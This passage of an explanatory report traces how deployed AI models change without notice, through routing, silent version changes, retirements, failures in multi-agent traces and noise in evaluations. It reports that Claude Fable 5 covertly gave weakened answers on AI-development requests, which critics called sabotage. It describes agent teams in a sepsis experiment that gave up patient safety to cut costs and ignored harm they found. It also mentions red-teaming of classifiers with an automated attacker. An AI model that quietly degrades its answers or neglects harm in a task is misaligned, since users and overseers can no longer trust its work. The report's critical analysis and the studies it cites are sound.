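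Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He said two other changes could have shortened the reasoning. One was the lower default effort, and the other was "adaptive thinking", introduced on 9 February, which lets the model determine how long to reason on each turn. He later read five transcripts from another user whose effort setting was already high. In a second comment, he said that the turns in which the model had made things up contained no reasoning, and that his team was investigating whether adaptive thinking was the cause.

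In its postmortem, Anthropic confirmed that it had lowered the effort setting but didn't mention adaptive thinking as a cause. The three changes leave most of Vanik's data unexplained. The number of files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. The memory fault overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the instruction to be brief came after the logs ended. Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, although Anthropic has not confirmed it as the cause.

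The logs are good evidence that the agent behaved differently for one programmer, but weaker evidence of why. Vanik also worked differently, running one to three sessions at a time in February and sometimes ten or more in March. In the last week of January the agent read 21.8 files per edit, so the measure probably varies a good deal with the task.

Some of the more striking figures are unreliable. The analysis reports an 80-fold rise in API requests between February and March, but it lists only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user messages in February. Each message needs at least one request, so the February count must be incomplete. It also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning by time of day, but the hour with the longest reasoning has just 13 samples.

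### Weeks without an explanation

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Cherny had closed Laurenzo's complaint as completed, and he commented on the turns without reasoning in a discussion on another website. Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that he welcomed the postmortem but pointed out that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

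Anthropic denied being secretive. It said it had listed the lower effort setting in its public record of updates and announced it in the program, and that the postmortem fully documented the technical causes. This defence is reasonable for the effort setting, which users could see and change, but it doesn't apply to the memory fault, which users couldn't have found in their settings and which Anthropic explained publicly only 13 days after fixing it. On 23 April, the company reset all subscribers' usage limits.

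Users also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made the product worse to save it. The company told Axios that its change to the effort setting had nothing to do with a shortage (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026), and it says it never degrades its models on purpose. But it also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. All three changes aimed to reduce waiting or token use, which would have saved computing power whatever the motive, so they are poor evidence of what the motive was. The memory fault looks like a mistake, because it made requests take more computing power to process.

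Willison had often been sceptical of claims that a model had got worse, but he accepted that these complaints described real problems. Anthropic credited users with helping to find them, especially those who sent reports through the program or posted examples that others could reproduce.

### Testing the reviewer on the fault it missed

After finding the memory fault, Anthropic ran its automated Code Review again on the pull requests that had introduced it. With access to the repositories needed to understand the change, Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began adding support for more repositories to Code Review.

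The result is encouraging because the fault was hard to see by looking at any one component. A human reviewer would need to know several codebases well to notice it, while a model can read all of them for each change. But Anthropic chose the repositories after it knew where the bug was. Before a release, a person or program has to work out which code is relevant, and in a large stack that may be the hardest part. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the fault shipped, so customers could not have used it to prevent a similar fault in March.

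One bug is too few to show how much a reviewer can be trusted. Anthropic did not say how many times it ran each model, or whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra repositories, so readers can't separate the effect of a better model from that of more context. A fuller test would run both models with and without the repositories, on many past bugs and on harmless changes, to count false alarms. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Claude Code team now turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to the reviewer that does not raise its score.

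Such testing matters more as people read less of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in mind. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) says that Claude writes about 90% of the program's code. It also reports that between June and September the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by 40%, engineers would still have reversed 20% more changes in total. The share reversed also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, which would have included the memory fault for its first days or weeks.

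paddo's main criticism is that every automated reviewer in this process is Claude, so all of them may overlook the same bug. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of 51 such reviews found at least one serious bug. The 51 reviews covered only a small number of changes, one of which accounts for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were correct, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected the count as well.

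## Which model answered: automatic routing and version changes

Claude Code's users at least knew which model was answering them, but ChatGPT's users often did not after OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 was a single name for several models and a router that chose among them, and Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought it was one model.

### How the router chose a model

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes two main models, a fast one that answers most questions and a slower one that reasons at length about harder problems. A router chose between them for each request, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over, so the name "GPT-5" covered at least four models. Developers could choose the reasoning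 models directly through the API.

OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. These signals can conflict, because a user may well prefer a quick answer to a slower, more accurate one. Continuous training meant the same question could go to a different model a month later, even if neither model had changed.

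### The launch

GPT-5's router failed on its first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had not worked for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) gives the same explanation. The fast model had presumably been answering questions that needed the reasoning model.

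A user who got a poor answer that day couldn't easily tell whether the reasoning model was weak, the router had picked the wrong model or a mini model had answered instead. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. He also said OpenAI was adjusting the router's decision boundary, the point at which it switches from one model to the other.

Users were also angry that OpenAI had removed older models without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people whose workflows had broken and others who missed the personality of GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI doubled the usage limits for its Plus subscribers and let them go back to GPT-4o. Later that month, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*, the model menu offered three versions of GPT-5 (Auto, Fast and Thinking) and listed GPT-4o by default for all paying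 users.

### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025, some subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement Willison reposted that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. It switched models message by message and would tell users which one was active if they asked.

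The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first described this kind of routing as a safeguard for the much narrower category of "acute distress". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and a model menu that had become "UI theater".

OpenAI had a good reason to treat a person in distress differently, but telling users about a model switch only when they ask is weak disclosure, because they have to suspect a switch before they would ask. Their question is also a new message, which may go back to the usual model, so the answer may not describe the reply they were wondering about.

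On 3 October, OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and said the model now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen Auto or a model without reasoning. ChatGPT would still tell users which model was answering if they asked.

### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limit

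Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company considered the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology dangerous if misused, so it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some flagged requests would be harmless.

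Under a different kind of safeguard, Fable would give weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Those requests would come mostly from the few people who do this work, and could be a large share of what they send. A researcher who received a bad training script couldn't have known whether the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had weakened its answer.

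Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed this but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

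By late 2026, flagged requests about AI development and biology went to another model, Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users see a notice and a reply labeled with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

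The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If an engineer at the clothing retailer asks for a summary of a server log that contains an attacker's code, Opus may write the summary even though the engineer asked nothing about hacking.

### What developers receive

API customers get automatic switching to another model only if they set it up. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a field that marks it as a refusal. A program that checks only the status code would treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

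If the developer has set up a fallback model, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where the switch happened. Later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model. Their responses don't have the marker, but the detailed usage record still shows which model answered. If the retailer's engineers logged only the model they had requested, they would attribute Opus's mistakes to Fable. In an application with several agents, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to the fallback model, so one task can involve two models.

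The model's name also doesn't identify which version of the classifiers is in use. When Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August, the change reached its own apps and API first, with Amazon Bedrock and other cloud platforms to follow. For a time, the same biology question to Fable 5 could be handled differently depending on where the customer bought access.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

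A company can also change the model behind a name without using a router. The best-known study of this, *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks, using the same prompts and a low temperature.

One task was to say whether a number was prime, after thinking step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

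Those figures come from the revised paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. The first version used only the primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported its larger fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks on that first test. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In their view, its behaviour had changed, but there was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

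The revised paper's detailed results allow a check on this objection:

| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

In March, GPT-4 recognised many of these composite numbers, so it was not answering "prime" every time. But Chen and colleagues drew them at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composite numbers end in an even digit or a 5. A program that checked only the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut. They also noticed that GPT-4 listed possible divisors without doing the divisions. The objection therefore still seems to hold after the revision, at least for primes.

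The programming test shows that a change in behaviour can cause failures even when the model writes better code. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Without the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. Any program that ran the answers directly would have failed much more often with the June version.

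Willison thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* (2023), he asked how developers could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

OpenAI now documents many such changes, though sometimes late. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the reasoning time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened it for the Extended setting too. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended to get more reasoning got less than before, under the same model name and setting. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to use fewer bullet points in its answers. That probably made the answers easier to read, but it could break a program that found each item by looking for its bullet.

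### Aliases, dated versions and retirement

Developers can avoid some of these changes by requesting a dated version, which names one fixed release, instead of an alias, which the company can switch to a newer model when it chooses. ChatGPT's menu offers a similar choice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, "Latest" now leads to GPT-6.2 for users who have received the update, while anyone who has explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol stays on it. OpenAI warns business customers that the model behind the "Instant" option can change as newer ones arrive.

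A dated version lasts only until the company retires it. Anthropic rejects requests for a model after its retirement date, but in *Model deprecations* it promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Customers can export a record of their API usage to find which applications still call an old model. Cloud platforms may have different retirement dates, so a retailer that buys Claude through one of them has to check that platform's dates.

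OpenAI's notice periods for retiring models in ChatGPT vary. On 28 May 2026, it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. In January, it had given only 15 days' notice for GPT-4o. None of these retirements changed the API. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. This is convenient for most people, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warns that the answers may differ when a user resumes an old chat. ChatGPT users might not notice the change, since they don't see failed requests as a developer might.

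### A chatbot tuned to a retired model

Suppose the clothing retailer built its chatbot on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic withdrew that model from its API on 15 June 2026, along with Opus 4. Make, a platform for building automated workflows, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either model would fail. It recommended replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6, so the retailer's engineers change the model name in their settings.

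Three parts of the chatbot had been tuned to Sonnet 4. The prompt instructs the model to work through the dates before giving a return deadline. The parser is written for a structured record with nothing before or after it. When the output filter finds "I'm sorry, I cannot", the old model's usual refusal, it transfers the customer to staff. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the new model differs from the old one in the ways GPT-4 changed in 2023.

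The parser fails first. The new model puts formatting marks around the record, so the parser rejects every answer and the engineers see a page of errors. They add a line of code to remove the marks, and the chatbot works again.

The other two faults produce no error messages. The new model refuses with "I can't help with that", which the filter doesn't recognise. If the model refuses 1% of 10,000 daily questions, 100 customers a day are refused without being transferred. The model also skips the date calculation and sometimes gives the wrong deadline. A customer who bought a coat on 3 November with 30 days to return it has until 3 December, but the chatbot might say 30 November.

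The engineers could have found all three faults by running both models on a few hundred past questions and comparing the results. They would have had to do this before 15 June, or at least save the old model's answers by then, because they could no longer run it afterwards. Sixty days should be enough to test one chatbot, but a company with dozens of applications, some built by people who have since left, may struggle to test them all in that time.

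Requesting a dated version would not have prevented this, since the version was retired. An alias would have spread the changes over time and perhaps made each one smaller, but the retailer would have had less control over when they arrived. For an application with a parser and a filter, requesting a dated version and scheduling a test of its replacement seems better.

### When automatic routing is worth it

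Cost is a strong argument for routing. If a reasoned answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, using the reasoning model for only the hardest 7% of questions makes the average answer 1.63 times as expensive as a quick one, rather than ten times, and most people get a reply sooner. Routing also spares users a choice that many can't make well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told them they no longer needed to pick the "right" model. TidBITS's *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT* (2025) adds that automatic selection could let a company improve its models without making users adjust each time.

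OpenAI has nevertheless largely abandoned routing by difficulty for individual users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 the company removed automatic switching to reasoning models from its free and cheapest paid plans. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief news summary, says the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but that daily use of ChatGPT had fallen because people preferred speed. At the assumed tenfold price, that rise would have made the average answer about 50% more expensive, so cost may have been part of the reason for the rollback. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better.

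By October 2026, the fast option on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switched to more reasoning for hard questions, even if the user asked ChatGPT to "think harder". OpenAI said ChatGPT could still switch for safety. This division makes sense because users can judge whether a better answer is worth the wait, but a safety check they could overrule would not stop anyone determined to misuse the model.

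A company can keep control of a safety check and still tell users when it has acted. From Fable 5's first day, Anthropic showed such notices for cybersecurity and biology, where it feared catastrophic misuse. The best argument for secrecy is that notices help attackers learn what gets through, and Anthropic takes this risk seriously enough to run a test with an automated attacker that starts again or goes back a few steps whenever a classifier blocks it. But since the company showed notices even in those two areas, it is hard to see why requests about AI development needed a hidden safeguard, especially one that gave legitimate users bad answers they had no reason to distrust.

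## Finding the step where a team of agents went wrong

A label naming the model can help explain a single bad answer. It helps much less when several agents work on a task together, because they may take a hundred steps between the request and the result, all using the same correctly labelled model. The trace usually shows what each agent did, but an engineer still has to work out which step caused the failure.

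### What a team's trace records

In a typical team, a manager agent reads the task, splits it into parts and hands each part to another agent with its own instructions and tools. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built teams of this kind, with one project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. Each agent works through its own queue of tasks and messages. The agents cannot see one another's reasoning, so they communicate only through messages and shared files.

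Each step in the trace has a number, the agent's name, its action, any reasoning the harness kept and any tool output. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) points out that the steps of different agents are interleaved. Step 41 may follow from step 12 and have nothing to do with step 40.

Suppose that on Friday 27 November 2026 the clothing retailer asks a team of agents to run a weekend coat sale. The retailer has 50 coats. A supplier's file lists 600 more, with the delivery date "04/12/2026", meaning 4 December.

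| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Manager | Asks the stock agent how many coats are in stock |
| 3 | Stock agent | Takes the delivery date for 12 April and reports 650 coats |
| 9 | Sales agent | Plans to sell 400 coats, citing the 650 in stock |
| 17 | Checker | Approves the plan because 400 is less than 650 |
| 22 | Sales agent | Opens the sale |
| 61 | Orders agent | Tries to ship a coat, and the warehouse software reports none left |

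The mistake was at step 3, but the only error message appeared at step 61, where the orders agent did nothing wrong. By step 9 the conversation no longer included the date, only the number 650, so the checker compared two numbers without opening the supplier's file.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Here that is step 3. Correcting step 17 would also have saved the sale, but step 3 came first. TraceElephant, a newer collection of failed runs, instead marks the point at which failure became inevitable. That would probably be step 22, since any agent could have corrected the number before the sale opened. An engineer who wants to stop dates being misread needs to find the decisive error, but the point at which failure became inevitable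 may be more useful for deciding where a person should approve the agents' work.

Real traces contain similar mistakes. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which a team of travel-planning agents mistook nightly hotel prices for the total price of two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but left the hotel total unchanged.

### Small error rates over many steps

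If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that every step is right is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a check after each step repairs 80% of the errors, only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and the chance rises to about 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰). But checkers make mistakes too, and if this one also spoiled one in every 500 correct steps, the chance would fall to about 67%.

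A single check at the end helps less. If it detects 80% of failed runs and the team reruns those tasks once, about 55% of tasks end with a clean run, and many tasks take twice the work.

These calculations overstate the risk of failure because they count every uncorrected error as fatal, and some errors don't affect the result. They also overstate the benefit of checking, because a checker can't always see an error. The checker in the coat sale relied on the stock agent's number, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped.

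### Two experiments from 2025

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators read traces from popular agent frameworks, which are software packages for building and connecting agents, and sorted the failures into 14 types. The latest version of the dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, with models including GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama.

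Some of the 14 types of failure come from the system's design, such as when agents repeat finished steps. Others arise between agents, such as when one withholds information another needs. The rest involve poor checking of the result. Adding a check improved the results of one team of programming agents but did not remove all the failures.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The dataset, Who&When, has 126 runs averaging 8.7 steps from automatically designed teams and 58 runs averaging 51.6 steps from hand-built teams.

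The researchers then gave the traces to language models, mainly GPT-4o, and compared three methods. The model read the whole trace at once, went through it step by step until it found the mistake, or repeatedly split the trace in two and chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole trace at once was best for naming the agent, with an average score of 53.5%, while going step by step was best for naming the step, with an average of 14.2%. The results were still unreliable with newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1.

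Naming the agent is easier than finding the step, partly because a team has far fewer agents than steps, but it is less useful to the retailer. Knowing that the stock agent made the mistake narrows the search, but that agent may have taken 20 steps, and only one of them involved the misread date.

### Accuracy in late 2026

The best methods now find the decisive step in nearly half of the Who&When failures. The table gives the best scores in comparisons published between August and November 2026, along with the 2025 result. The two scores in each row may come from different methods.

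| Test | Failed runs | Average steps | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | 184 | 22 | 70% | 47% |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 | 69% | 72% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Not reported | 71% | 38% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | 54% | 24% |

Luo and colleagues got their results by using a program to select what the model reads. The program works backwards from the end of the trace, following recorded handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or names that appear in more than one step. In the coat sale, it would probably follow the number 650 from the sales agent's plan back to step 3. The model then receives the steps the program found in detail, with a brief outline of the rest, and identifies the decisive step in a single call.

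With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method named the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 46.2%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, it named the right step in 46.7%. The researchers gave the models the correct answer to each task, which an engineer investigating a real failure may not have. But *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar scores without those answers. With Claude Opus 5, its method found the right step in 55.2% of the short runs and 29.3% of the long ones, or about 47% overall.

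A better model alone was not enough on the long runs. Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in only two of the 58 long traces when it read each one from start to finish, compared with 19 when it used CoLFA and 21 when it used an older method that analyses the trace in several rounds.

The high step score on *Who&When Pro* comes from short, artificial failures. Its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, so they know for certain where each run went wrong. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max identified the faulty step 72.4% of the time with no special method. Natural errors in long runs are much harder to find, and the best step score on TraceElephant in the same study was 38.4%.

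LongRCA Bench is closest to the work that agents now do, because it uses natural failures from programming, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks. The decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end. The best method in the paper found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. Luo and colleagues later reached 23.6% with a different method and model, using about 22,000 tokens per trace. A method in which a model examines one step at a time could use 950,000 tokens per trace, and it found only 7.6% of the errors.

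### How far to trust the scores

A method can score well without analysing the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that results depend on where the labelled steps usually are. If most of a test's decisive errors came at step 2, a program that always answered "step 2" would score well. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone. Scores for identifying the agent at fault need a similar comparison. On LongRCA Bench, always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time, compared with the best score of 54%.

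People also disagree about which step caused the failure. Two annotators examining the same LongRCA trace chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers removed cases that remained ambiguous. If annotators err independently and never make the same error, each is right about 63% of the time, because 0.63² is about 0.40. This rough estimate suggests that the programs still do much worse than a careful person, and that a careful person is often wrong too.

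An engineer could test a suspected step by correcting it and running the rest of the task again. One success would prove little, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the team completes the task half the time anyway, correcting a harmless step would seem to work half the time. Five successes in a row would be much better evidence, since they would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Luo and colleagues have not tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies leads to successful repairs. For now, an engineer could reasonably use the method to decide where to start reading, but it is too unreliable for assigning blame.

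### When no agent takes responsibility

Some failures have no obviously wrong step because the harm comes from something that every agent failed to do. To study this, Srinivasan and colleagues asked their nine-agent teams and single agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

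The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them, which meant an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

Teams generally gave up more than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, agents built a news recommender and had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models had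 gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and answer yes-or-no questions. Did any agent run the finished program on real data? Did any notice that the program was harming patients? If so, did an agent try to fix the problem, pass it to someone else, explain it away or ignore it? The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation.

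With Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, found harm less often and were less likely to fix what they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on safety. After statistical adjustment for testing, finding harm and attempting fixes, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of it.

This is good evidence, but not proof, of diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its answers. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study used only Claude models.

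The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team:

| Arrangement | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Safety lead and written safety specification | Reliably matched single agents |
| Safety lead alone | Worked with three of five models |
| Written safety specification alone | Small, inconsistent improvement |
| Group chat | Partial improvement with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
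| Review by other programmers, separate reviewers or the manager | No reliable improvement, even with instructions to look for safety problems |
| Every programmer responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Programmers must report concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. Giving all eight that responsibility didn't work, which is consistent with diffusion of responsibility. The written specification seems to have worked differently, since it did not make agents test more but probably made them more cautious in their own parts of the program. On the recommender task, the lead and specification together were again the most reliable arrangement, although they closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6.

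The coat sale had a checker to approve the plan, but nobody was responsible for making sure the coats existed. Under the arrangement that worked best here, the retailer would make one agent responsible for the whole sale and give it authority to query the warehouse and stop the sales agent.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found related problems when each agent works for a different person. In all four settings tested, each with a shared resource such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget, these teams did worse than a single coordinator that served everyone. With Opus 5, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

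In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message one another did worse than agents that could only use the shared calendar and patient notes. Better instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The researchers had told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending a call. A lead agent also improved the Claude teams' results on the computing budget at every team size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people outperformed the coordinator.

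### The case for fewer layers

Using fewer agents, and less software to connect them, leaves fewer places to search when something fails. Many developers have complained that LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to tools and data, leaves them too much to search. *The Spaghetti Code Behind the AI Boom*, a programmer's essay, argues that such libraries keep adding abstractions to suit current models, which then break when a new model needs different settings. Developers end up with "a wrapper library to manage the wrapper library". The essay recommends small tools and connecting code that developers write themselves. Its evidence is one LangChain file, which illustrates the frustration but doesn't show how common the problem is.

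In 2024, Anthropic similarly advised developers to start with the simplest design that works and add complexity only when it clearly helps.

Research gives this advice some support. Cemri and colleagues observed that teams often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 10,000 runs in which agents did worse with a poorly specified plan than with no plan, so adding a planning stage can make an agent worse. But large teams can do work that would be hard to organise otherwise. Paliskara and colleagues cite OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as the work of many agents.

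Defenders of frameworks reply that the software can record every message and tool call in a standard form, and save progress so that a run that crashes at step 60 doesn't have to start again. Developers who write their own connecting code have to build these features themselves or do without them. The methods for finding errors also depend on good records. CoLFA follows handoffs between agents, so it would have much less information if the harness saved only the final messages. But a framework is also another dependency, and agent frameworks were one way that LiteLLM reached computers whose owners had never chosen it.

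Another reply is that stronger models will need less scaffolding, meaning the prompts, planning stages and extra agents that developers add to make up for a model's weaknesses. This seems partly right. On the short traces of Who&When Pro, Qwen3.8-Max on its own found the right step more often than the specialised system that Su and colleagues built around a smaller model. But on long traces, Sonnet 5.5 needed a lot of help to find the error. The sepsis experiment also gives a reason not to wait for better models, because the most capable model had the largest gap between team and single agent.

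The retailer's support chatbot could probably call the model directly and keep a simple log. A team of agents that runs for hundreds of steps needs detailed records and a way to recover from crashes. For these, the retailer would have to choose between a framework that many other companies use and a smaller program that its own engineers understand.

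## When test results depend on the stack and not only the model

The clothing retailer could run the framework and the smaller program through the same evaluation and compare their scores, but the difference would be hard to interpret. An evaluation of an agent also measures the computer it works on, the servers behind the model and the program that marks the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment in which changing only the resource limits moved a score by six percentage points, which is often more than the gap between the best models on a coding leaderboard.

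### What an agent evaluation measures

In a simple test, a model answers a fixed list of questions and a program marks the answers, so the computer running the test hardly matters. In an agent test, the model uses a computer to install packages, write and run code, read the errors and try again. Its success depends partly on how much memory and time it has and on whether it can reach the internet.

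A grader is the program that marks the result. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's trace from the outcome, the state the agent leaves behind. If the retailer's refund agent writes "Your refund is on its way", a grader that reads only the message will pass it, while one that checks the payments database may find no refund. Two teams using different graders could therefore report different scores for the same agent on the same tasks.

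### Six resource settings

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, on Google's cloud. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the containers, the isolated environments in which the tasks run. Most of these faults were unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark's developers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount it guarantees and the hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so if that was 2 GB, a task that briefly needed 2.1 GB would end at once. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated short overruns, so the two set-ups tested models under different conditions even though both followed the same recommendation.

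Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six settings, from this strict limit to no limit, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

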